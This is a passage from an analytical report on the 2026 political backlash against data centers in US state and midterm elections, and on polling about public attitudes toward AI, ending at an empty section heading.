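Abbott had separately told the state's environmental regulators to stop approving permits related to data centers. They resumed approvals in November, two weeks after he lost reelection, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reported that ERCOT had finished its audit early and that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a new moratorium in January. ERCOT still has to study whether the grid can supply a project that passes the audit before the project can connect.

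President Trump criticized Abbott in August, saying Texas would be mistaken to turn away an industry that could become bigger than oil. Abbott told ABC that developers had moved into communities without winning their support. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized the dispute and Trump's claim that the companies were building their own power plants instead of draining the grid. Axios judged that claim only partly true, and Abbott's audit asked each project whether it was building its own plant. Trump also overstated how far Abbott had gone, since the August letter still praised the jobs that came with "national leadership in technological innovation and investment."

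### Shapiro's order

In 2025 Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted that Amazon's $20 billion plan for data centers was the largest private investment in the state's history. In February 2026 he announced standards for developers, the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Requirements, which have no connection to Hawley's GRID Act. The standards, which were voluntary at first, cover energy costs, openness with communities, jobs and the environment. The state House passed a bill to make them law, but the Republican-controlled Senate didn't take it up, and on August 18 Shapiro signed an executive order instead.

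The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) lets a developer planning a data center of more than 25 megawatts refuse the standards and still apply for permits, on worse terms. That is weaker than Columbia Gorge News's description, which said the order made the standards legally binding and gave communities a veto. It is also weaker than Parekh thought, since he took the order to let the state block data centers outright.

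| | Developer signs an agreement to follow the standards | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| State starts reviewing applications | After the signing | After all local approvals and any water authorization |
| State issues permits | One by one, after local approval | Only after reviewing every application |
| State's permit deadline guarantees | Apply after local approval | Don't apply |
| Sales tax exemption | Available | Unavailable |

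Both kinds of developer need local approval, so signing mainly saves time and preserves the tax exemption. For a hyperscale project, the exemption is probably the stronger incentive, because it could be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Aton and Marshall's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (2026) reports that the order will "effectively halt" projects that local officials oppose. But a town that could refuse zoning approval already had most of that power. The order adds to it by stopping developers from getting state permits first and then using them to pressure local officials, whom Shapiro had accused "predatory developers" of trying to bully.

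Some other provisions are also limited. The permit rules apply only to applications filed after August 18. State agencies may no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers, but towns still can, so the order wouldn't prevent the kind of private dealing that angered residents of Festus. Shapiro can't dictate electricity rates to the state's utility commission, so the order directs his energy counsel to "advocate" for rules that would make data centers pay their own connection costs and lose power before other customers in an emergency.

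### Candidates who followed

Stacy Garrity, Pennsylvania's Republican treasurer, who ran against Shapiro, said in January that the state should welcome more data centers. By August she was campaigning for a temporary moratorium and attacking Shapiro for welcoming data centers. Elliott (2026) noted in *The GOP’s Data Center Panic* that her new position was stricter than Shapiro's order.

Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, also went from supporting construction to proposing a one-year moratorium. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had once said Michigan shouldn't proceed without federal guardrails, but by August he was instead emphasizing conditions on power costs, water and local consent.

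The fastest reversal was in Florida. Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor, mocked opponents of data centers and said, "There ain't no bans coming." A few weeks later he spent more than $2 million on one advertisement promising to protect Florida from the centers.

Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, broke with Trump, a close ally. He called his Democratic opponent "Data Center David Crowley" and opposed the state's tax incentives for the industry. VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Tiffany's advertisements attacked Crowley for suggesting that Wisconsin could become an AI data hub "for the entire globe."

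Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner and a member of Abbott's own party, called for a statewide moratorium in May, before Abbott proposed any restrictions. He dismissed the August audit as "all hat and no cattle" and demanded "laws with teeth," TechSpot reported. Hinojosa also criticized Abbott, blaming rising electric bills on his approval of data centers and on his donors in the AI industry.

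The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaign efforts, worried most about Ohio. In an August memo, it wrote that "data centers are the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," hurting him more than anything else in the race. According to Parekh, the memo treated data centers as a toxic brand that no single candidate could fix. If that was right, changing position would give a Republican only limited help, especially while Trump kept praising data centers. Elliott made a similar point about Trump. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican running for governor of Ohio, promised to pause data center approvals there anyway.

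### New evidence or fear of losing

Most of the politicians who changed sides said they had learned something, though their critics thought they were afraid of losing. Shapiro told reporters that feedback from his conversations with residents "has shaped my perspective on this," according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *ICYMI*.

Shapiro's explanation has the most support. He announced his standards in February, before the national polls of March and while Garrity still favored more data centers. He also had evidence on costs. PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and all or part of 12 other states, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high. Data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the cost of the last four auctions, according to figures from PJM's independent market monitor cited in Shapiro's order.

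But he already knew that power was getting more expensive when he celebrated Amazon's plan, because he had negotiated a cap on PJM's auction prices months before, in early 2025. The Senate's inaction explains why he used an executive order, but the election better explains why he toughened his standards in August, when his opponent was campaigning on the issue. He probably believed in the standards and wanted voters to notice them.

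In Texas, ERCOT warned in April that demand for power could quadruple by 2032, largely because of data centers. That gave Abbott a good reason for his June proposals. The August directive looks more like a campaign measure, because it mostly rearranged checks ERCOT was already going to make and presented them as a halt. Cal Jillson, a political scientist quoted in FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, thought even the June proposals conflicted with Abbott's earlier efforts to attract data centers.

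Hochul said the scale of New York's 30 pending applications had helped convince her. By May, projects seeking to connect to the state's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. Most of the applicants were therefore already waiting when she ruled out a moratorium. The important change between May and July was that the legislature passed a stricter bill. Her order let her support a popular policy on terms the industry preferred.

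Fear of losing doesn't fully explain Hochul's position either. She led her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, by 50 percent to 41 percent in a September poll by Siena University. Voters had supported her moratorium two to one in Siena's August poll, so she may instead have seen a political advantage. Any advantage was small, since only 2 percent of likely voters told Quinnipiac in October that data centers were the most important issue in the race. Far more chose the economy (22 percent) or the cost of living (19 percent), though data centers can affect both.

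The polls don't fully explain when these politicians changed sides. Two national polls in March already showed majorities opposed to local data centers, but most of the politicians switched between June and August. Annenberg found that opposition had risen by 12 points, but its interviews ended on July 19, after Abbott's first proposals and Hochul's order, so neither could have been a response to that finding. It may have influenced candidates in August, but by then they could also see rivals using the issue against each other. For Donalds and Rogers, who announced new positions during their campaigns, fear of losing is the simpler explanation. In Donalds's case, the evidence on costs can't have changed much in a few weeks.

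In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that support for or opposition to data centers consistently decided elections, so candidates may fear the issue more than they need to.

Mills is the clearest exception to the electoral explanation. She was trailing in a Democratic primary for the US Senate when she vetoed a bill that nearly all her party's legislators supported, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The veto helped one small town and risked losing Democratic votes elsewhere in Maine.

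### What the defenders said

Mills wanted to protect the Jay project for its jobs and property taxes. She expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, while the developer estimated up to 1,000 and 150. Even by the developer's estimate, the project would require about $3.7 million of investment per permanent job, so a town that mainly wants lasting work might do better with another business. But earlier redevelopment plans in Jay had failed.

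Construction work matters more to the building trades unions, whose members move from one project to the next. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, supported Shapiro's standards because he thought workers could have construction careers, environmental protection and affordable energy. "We do not have to choose among them," he said in *A model for the nation*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. Crowley took a similar position in Wisconsin, saying that data centers "are not all created equal."

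Blakeman opposed New York's moratorium. He admitted that data centers raised problems with water and energy, but accused Hochul of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and asked what she had been doing for the previous four years. He thought she should have brought everyone together to agree on rules without stopping construction. His complaint that she was unprepared was fair, but he didn't address the argument that a state should have rules before it approves the next 30 projects.

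The tax argument depends on how much a government gives away to attract a project. The Gilmer Mirror reported in a November headline that Texas cities and counties were forgoing $1 billion in local taxes for data centers in exchange for "minimal job guarantees." Maine's new law on incentives and Shapiro's conditions on the sales tax exemption both address this problem without stopping construction.

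Melanie Sachs, who chairs the energy committee in Maine's legislature, said the veto might protect the project in Jay but had "significant potential consequences for all ratepayers," according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Mills had already argued in her veto letter that the developers would use an old paper mill's existing buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, and so avoid the harm to ratepayers that legislators feared. Few of the farms and fields where companies want to build data centers have a comparable power supply.

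## What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and at least five governorships that Republicans had held. The same day, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. The local votes are direct evidence of what people think about data centers, but the candidates' victories are much harder to interpret because voters were also unhappy about prices and President Trump.

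### The elections of 2025

Electricity had already been a campaign issue a year earlier. About 6 in 10 New Jersey voters called their utility bills a major problem, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy’s still the main thing* (2025). Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, won the governorship there after campaigning on the cost of living. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, nearly half of voters named the economy as the state's most important issue. Those voters favored the Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, by more than 20 points, Good Morning America reported. In Georgia, Democrats took two seats on the commission that regulates the state's largest electric utility.

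Of the three elections, only Georgia's was mainly about electricity, and people can worry about their power bills without blaming data centers. But Democrats won all three, which gave them a good reason to talk about power bills in 2026.

### Congress and the governorships

Democrats' new majorities in Congress included several seats where data centers were a campaign issue. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50 percent to 45, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Brown's advertisements said Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and named a huge data center under construction in Wood County. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom her advertisements called "Data Center Darline." Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argued that data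 centers also contributed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

Five governorships changed parties, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites Politico's judgment that Democrats won Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to restrict data center development.

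- In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, promised a new moratorium in January.
- In Ohio, the winning Democrat promised to restrict development, but the Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, had promised to pause approvals. A voter who wanted fewer data centers could have chosen either of them.
- In Georgia, the winner also promised restrictions, in a state where Senator Raphael Warnock, a fellow Democrat, already wanted a moratorium.

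Data Center Watch found that in 34 governors' races the Associated Press had called, 32 winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. By autumn few candidates in either party opposed all regulation, so the 32 wins are unsurprising. The number who supported a ban or moratorium is a better guide to how many states might stop construction.

Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory. Ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water. But James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, won Texas by 12 points the same day, so Tucker may have won mainly because it was a very good year for Texas Democrats.

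### The local ballot measures

Alex Lundry of Redbud Consulting built a website, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), to track the local votes. It includes bans, limits on size, rezonings, agreements with developers and advisory questions. It sorts the results into "restrict" and "allow" because a yes vote restricted data centers in some places and allowed them in others. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) gives results for the measures in this table.

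| Place | What voters decided | Result | Winning side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers | Overturned | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | The village's deal with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant | Overturned | About 80% |
| Morgan County, Illinois | Whether to restrict data centers | Restrict | 88% |
| Alhambra, California | Whether to lock in the city's ban | Yes | 83%, with ballots still uncounted |
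| Seven votes in Maine | Moratoriums and pauses | Restrict | 74% on average |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Whether to require a review and hearing for large industrial projects | Rejected | About 75% |

Wilmington voters rejected the rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through over the summer. They may have wanted to keep another developer from using the new zoning. Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a yes vote would have allowed a data center, including advisory questions in five Illinois townships.

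The "allow" side won only in Harwood, where the 430 voters rejected an independent review and a public hearing for big industrial projects. The question didn't use the words "data center." In the nine measures that left those words out, the restricting side averaged 64 percent, against 76 percent in the other 38. Some voters probably didn't know they were voting on data centers, or disliked extra rules for industry in general.

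Other counts differ slightly, but no reasonable way of counting would change the result much. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 measures, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that it lost 39 of 41. Some of the difference may come from how each source counts several questions in one town. Lundry counts Wilmington's rezonings as four measures, though they were one dispute.

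These places aren't a random sample of the country. Wilmington voted because residents had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and towns that don't oppose data centers have little reason to hold a vote. The 47 measures drew about 260,000 votes, less than 3 percent of the votes cast in the Texas Senate race. Still, the restricting side won 73 percent of them, close to the 71 percent of Americans who told Gallup in March that they opposed a data center in their area. The 88 percent vote in Morgan County can't have come from only one party.

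### What the exit poll asked

News coverage of the midterms most often quoted an exit poll as evidence of the backlash's influence. In that poll, 56 percent of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote for Congress. Mathis took the number from Time.

The survey was probably the Voter Poll. CBS News said in 2025 that the research company SSRS ran the poll that year for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. Several of these organizations published results in 2026 under their own names. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and ABC's tables have about 79,500 respondents for most questions, so both appear to come from the same interviews.

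For the exit poll, SSRS combined interviews at polling places with mailed invitations, phone calls, text messages and online panels to reach people who voted early or by mail. In 2026 it put some questions to only half the sample, but nearly 40,000 people still answered, so chance alone is unlikely to have moved the 56 percent by more than a point.

The question's wording is a bigger problem, because Time and Reason both paraphrase it without quoting it in full. Time's summary says 56 percent of voters called data centers a "major" factor. Reason, citing NBC's exit poll, says a majority called them "either crucial or a major factor," which suggests that the total combines two answers. If the 56 percent does, the share of voters who considered data centers crucial could be much smaller. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a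 major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue."

A question about major factors also lets people choose as many as they like. In October, NBC asked voters to name the single most important issue facing the country, and 3 percent chose AI data centers. The 3 percent and 56 percent figures are compatible because an issue can matter to a voter without being the most important one.

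The answer also doesn't show which candidate data centers led someone to support. A construction worker who wanted work building data centers could call them a major factor and vote for a Republican who welcomed them. CBS found that most opponents of local data centers backed Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

It also doesn't establish that data centers changed anyone's vote. In ABC's results, 34 percent of voters were Democrats, 33 percent were Republicans, and 33 percent were independents or something else. Even if everyone in the last group called data centers a major factor, 23 of the 56 points would have to come from Democrats and Republicans, so at least two-fifths of the people who gave that answer belonged to a party. Almost all of them probably voted the way they usually do, since 98 percent of Democrats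 and 93 percent of Republicans voted for their own party's House candidates.

A separate Hart Research exit poll, commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue that year. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, found immigration to be the exception in NBC's results. The lead on data centers would be better evidence if it were clearly larger than the party's lead on other issues.

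### Prices, Trump and the national swing

The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002, so Democrats would probably have gained seats even without a backlash against AI. They had other advantages too. CBS News (2026) reported that voters who thought the economy was bad, who found inflation a hardship or whose finances had worsened in two years backed Democrats for the House. The three-quarters of voters who did not consider themselves part of Trump's MAGA movement chose Democrats by 71 percent to 27.

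ABC's results imply that Democrats won the national House vote by about 10 points after losing it by almost 3 in 2024, a swing of about 13 points. If data centers moved many votes, the Ohio Senate race is a good place to look for the effect, since Republicans' own campaign committee had called data centers the anchor around Husted's neck. Brown lost an Ohio Senate race by almost 4 points in 2024 and won this one by about 5, a swing of about 9 points, which is smaller than the national swing.

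This comparison can't rule out an effect, because Brown was the incumbent in 2024 and faced a different opponent. He might also have done worse in 2026 without the data center issue. According to CBS News (2026), Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for him, but so did independents and people who rated the economy badly. Many voters must have belonged to all three groups. Still, the Ohio result shows no sign of a large extra swing against the candidate most closely identified with data centers.

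Newsweek tried to measure the effect across Congress by rating members from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) says that those most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose, because 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. The article doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, so its figures don't show that boosters were more likely to lose. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so in a year when Republicans lost, most of the defeated members would have been supporters of data centers anyway. The article also gives two of five defeated Republican senators as "60 percent," when the correct figure is 40 percent.

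Television advertising gives another reason for doubt. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on ads mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. But Reason noted that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before the election, strategists in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

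Reason still concluded that 2026 was a data center election. It suggested that the ads failed to help because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart. That is plausible, but candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message, in which case their weaker results are weak evidence of whether it worked.

Lundry thinks this was an election about affordability, and that data centers were "the part of it voters could see." That view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Electricity is part of the cost of living, so anger at data centers probably added to anger at prices, and no survey can separate the two neatly. But high prices don't fully explain the opposition to data centers. On the ten advisory questions that asked whether residents wanted data centers, the side favoring restrictions averaged 81 percent,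 more than for any other kind of measure Lundry lists. Some of those voters would presumably oppose a data center even if it paid for all its own power.

### Why Mike Rogers still lost

In Michigan's Senate race, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeated Republican Mike Rogers, who had endorsed a one-year moratorium on data center construction. El-Sayed had emphasized conditions for new projects, so voters who cared only about stopping construction had a good reason to choose Rogers. His loss suggests that opposition to data centers was not enough to win the seat.

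Rogers had earlier supported building data centers, so some voters may not have believed his later criticism of them. El-Sayed had been critical for longer and told voters that "people really effing hate data centers." Rogers also shared a party with Trump, who kept praising data centers. Republican strategists had warned in August that no single candidate could fix that problem.

Other Republicans who had moved toward the popular position also lost, including Ramaswamy in Ohio, Stacy Garrity in Pennsylvania and Tom Tiffany in Wisconsin. The two Republicans most closely tied to the Ratepayer Protection Act, Gabe Evans in the House and Husted in the Senate, also lost.

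These defeats show that taking the popular side on data centers couldn't protect a Republican from everything else voters disliked. They don't prove that changing position was a mistake, since each candidate might have lost by more without it. The AI industry's money didn't reliably protect its allies. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes pro-AI super PACs as struggling to turn spending into victories.

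### What the winners can do

State officials have the most direct power over data center construction, and Democrats gained full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. Starting in 2027, Pennsylvania Democrats can pass the stalled bill on Governor Josh Shapiro's data center standards without Republican votes.

Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, has the same opportunity. He opposed any moratorium at first, but under pressure from Tiffany he came to support one, along with an end to the sales tax exemption for data centers. Two days after the election, he told the Associated Press that he was discussing rules to make developers disclose more about their water and energy use, to require community support for a project, and to protect ratepayers and taxpayers from its energy costs. His list did not include the moratorium he had campaigned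 on.

Texas, Ohio and Georgia aren't among the five states, so their new governors will probably need some Republican votes to pass laws. Hinojosa may not need a law to begin, since she could write to the utility commission and the grid operator as Abbott did in August. But Abbott appointed the commissioners, and they may be less willing to follow instructions from a Democrat. A long pause in Texas would matter far more to the industry than the local measures did. The real estate company JLL expects the state to overtake northern Virginia as the world's largest data center market by 2030, the Associated Press reported.

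In Washington, where Trump can veto bills, Democrats were planning investigations. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Gioino points out that questioning them on camera would not lower power bills. She identifies a few AI bills with bipartisan support. One would protect workers who report AI risks and another would give researchers public access to computing power, but neither would affect what households pay for electricity.

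### Lower bills or more investment

Democrats promised to lower the cost of living, but the data centers they want to restrict are part of an investment boom that supports economic growth. The boom also provides work for members of building trades unions, many of which oppose moratoriums.

This choice is harder under some policies than others. Gioino cites Cornell researchers who found that data center operators pay only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. At that rate, if a utility spends $100 million on new lines and equipment to serve data centers, other customers pay $62 million. Making the operators pay the whole amount would protect those customers, and most large companies would probably build anyway. A moratorium would also protect customers, but it would give up the construction jobs and tax revenue.

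Neither policy would quickly lower anyone's bill. Stopping a data center in 2027 prevents costs that might not have arrived for years, but it doesn't remove the cost of power plants and lines that utilities have already built. Wholesale electricity prices near some data centers have risen by as much as 267 percent in five years, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Gioino cites. A governor who halts construction in January could easily face reelection with bills still rising and less investment.

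Each state also has to consider its neighbors. If Wisconsin imposes a moratorium and Indiana doesn't, a developer can build in Indiana instead, and Wisconsin loses the tax revenue without reducing the nation's demand for power. Because the two states share a regional grid, their households could still pay for some of the same new transmission lines. This is a good argument for states to act together or for national rules, though Trump can veto those.

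### What the industry expected

According to the Time report that Mathis cites, technology companies expected Democrats to summon their executives to hearings and undo Republican efforts to block state AI laws, but did not expect construction to stop. Politico wrote that the results were "unlikely" to halt the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive to build, and that companies such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon could turn to states with fewer restrictions. Finding such states will be harder if most governors keep their promises, though only a third of the winners in Data Center Watch's count backed a ban or moratorium.

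Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said people should expect the winners to want to deliver on promises of a moratorium. He warned of "real world consequences," including the loss of tax revenue and of payments from technology companies. Two days after the election, OpenAI asked federal, state and local officials to write "clear rules for how the industry builds."

Few officials had acted on the results by early December, since most of the winners wouldn't take office until January. Some sitting members of Congress made new demands. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a pause on advanced AI development to be on her party's agenda on "day 1," and Senator Hawley called for a national moratorium on data centers. Texas regulators moved in the other direction by resuming environmental permits in November, which gave developers about two months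 to obtain them before Hinojosa took office.

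## How AI companies explained their unpopularity

Many AI executives expected people to like the technology more as it improved their lives. In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima said poll after poll was challenging this claim, though the report didn't name anyone who had made it.

In April 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the industry needed to explain why AI would be good for people, their families and society (Angelo, 2026). In August, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, attributed much of the backlash to the industry's failure to make products that "regular people" like, according to a TechCrunch article by Sarah Perez excerpted in *AI Crisis of Trust*. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejected a marketing campaign and wrote, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

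Lehane wanted better explanations, Chesky better products and Amodei bigger results, but all three assumed that people would approve of AI once they saw its benefits. Promoters of earlier inventions made similar promises. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI* (2026) recalled that radio was supposed to bring "perpetual peace on earth" and television to end war. Both became popular without bringing peace, so a technology can win people over just by being useful.

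If ordinary use is enough to make people approve of AI, approval should rise as more people use it, and should be higher among users than non-users. Amodei's version depends on AI curing cancer first, so polls can't test it yet.

### Use grew but approval didn't

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 49 percent said they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024. Some of the increase may come from a change in the question's wording (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). *Human Purpose in Peril*, a report from Elon University (Rainie and Anderson 2026), also found rapid growth, with 65 percent of adults using AI language models weekly in May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2025.

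Pew and Gallup have each tracked approval of AI for several years by repeating their own question. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the yearly results. Gallup, with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm or more good, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results. The table shows both alongside Pew's figures for ChatGPT use.

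| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned than excited | Say AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 22% | 52% | 40% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 39% |

ChatGPT use more than doubled, but both measures of opinion ended about where they began. The executives' claim had looked more plausible in 2025, because the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI had fallen by nine points in two years. In 2026 that share rose almost all the way back, even though more Americans considered themselves knowledgeable about AI.

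The largest change in the Pew series came earlier, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. Most Americans had never used ChatGPT at that point, so bad experiences with chatbots can't have caused much of the increase.

### How users differ from non-users

The second prediction has more support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults about their use of AI, its likely effects over ten years, and data centers. Heavy users were those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the previous month, light users less often, and non-users never.

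| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were much more positive about AI's overall effect, though they were still evenly divided. They were also more hopeful about areas where AI might help people directly. In the center's spring survey, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users.

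The three groups barely differed on jobs, privacy and local data centers. Only 253 people were non-users, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. Opposition to local data centers rose between spring and summer by 12 points among heavy users and 11 points among non-users.

Other surveys also found that people who use AI like it more. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reported on a 2025 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of daily users of generative AI called it just another advance that people would learn to use, compared with 35 percent of people who never used it. Russell, Smith and Cousens polled 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 for *Views of AI and data centers* (2025) and found that frequent users viewed AI far more favorably than other people did.

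In *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) report on Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 workers. At organizations that had adopted AI, about two-thirds of workers said it had made them more productive. But people at these organizations were also more likely to think new technology would probably eliminate their job within five years (23 percent, compared with 18 percent of all workers), perhaps partly because they had seen AI work well.

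Rainie and Anderson found that most users reacted positively to their own use of AI. But 51 percent felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39 percent thought they were becoming too dependent on it, and 22 percent had felt manipulated.

### Why users may like AI more

None of these comparisons proves that using AI makes people like it, because people who already like it are more likely to use it. Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 like AI and 60 don't. If 30 of those who like it use it, and 18 of those who don't, then 63 percent of users like AI but only 19 percent of non-users do, even though using it changed nobody's mind.

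The reasons non-users give suggest that this explains a good part of the difference. Among workers who had access to AI tools but didn't use them, 46 percent preferred to keep working as they were, and about four in ten had ethical objections. Only about a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful. In the Pew survey, six in ten people who didn't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and roughly seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

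A better test would be to follow people as they begin using AI and see whether their opinions change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, so it could make this comparison, but its report doesn't include it.

Even if using AI makes people like it more, the effect on national opinion might be too small to notice. Pew's figures imply that about 16 more people in every 100 were using chatbots in 2026 than in 2024. If each of them had moved from the non-users' level of pessimism about AI's effect on the country (54 percent) to the light users' level (40 percent), national pessimism would have fallen by about 2 points. If they had moved to the heavy users' level, it would have fallen by about 4. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 8 points in one year, so using AI could have made people somewhat friendlier to it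 while something else pushed opinion further the other way.

### Young adults and opinion abroad

The executives' claim is hardest to reconcile with the views of young adults. In the Pew survey, 66 percent of Americans under 30 said they used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. Yet 48 percent of the younger group expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and only 14 percent expected it to help. In the older group, 35 percent expected harm, 15 percent expected help, and many were unsure.

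Young adults' opinion of AI was also getting worse. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 percent to 20 percent in 2026. Another Gallup survey, which Axios cited, found that only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

Many young people may use AI because they think they have to. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina said she needed to learn it to compete for jobs, even if doing so conflicted with her ethics. Such use adds to a company's customer numbers without earning it goodwill. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in a year, to 75 percent.

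The claim fits some other groups better than others. Asian Americans were the most likely to use chatbots (70 percent) and were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help them personally than to harm them. Women trailed men in chatbot use by 11 points in 2024 and had caught up by 2026, but they were still half as likely to expect AI to be good for society (11 percent versus 22 percent).

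Opinion of AI was more favorable in the rest of the world. According to Stanford figures reported by Axios, the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 34 percent of Americans expected more good than harm in their own daily lives. The two questions differ, however. The global figures may also predate a decline like the American one, since Gallup found that American opinion was improving in 2025 too. Young Europeans don't seem much happier about AI. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission found the same fear among younger workers.

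### Doomers, the press and social media

In the May report that To Vima republished, Lehane blamed the industry's unpopularity on "doomers" who promoted worst-case scenarios, negative news coverage, and lingering anger at social media companies. He said people will be afraid "if you're going to constantly and consistently talk about AI from a fear perspective." In April, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, he had called some of the conversation about AI irresponsible. He also criticized optimists who promise everyone a beach house and time to paint.

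The evidence for the social media part of the explanation is fairly good. Of the 13 areas the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, people were most pessimistic about privacy, followed by children's safety online. Both were common complaints about social media before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

The evidence that news coverage caused the fear is weaker. If it did, people who had heard the most about AI should be the most negative. In the Pew survey, 39 percent of adults who had heard a lot about AI expected it to harm society, compared with 41 percent of those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were also more likely to expect benefits. Many of them probably use AI, which could hide some effect of the coverage.

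The doomers' predictions of disaster probably didn't cause the summer's rise in opposition to data centers. If they had, they should also have made people more pessimistic about AI. But over the same months, the share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 percent to 39, a change small enough to be chance.

### Executives' own warnings

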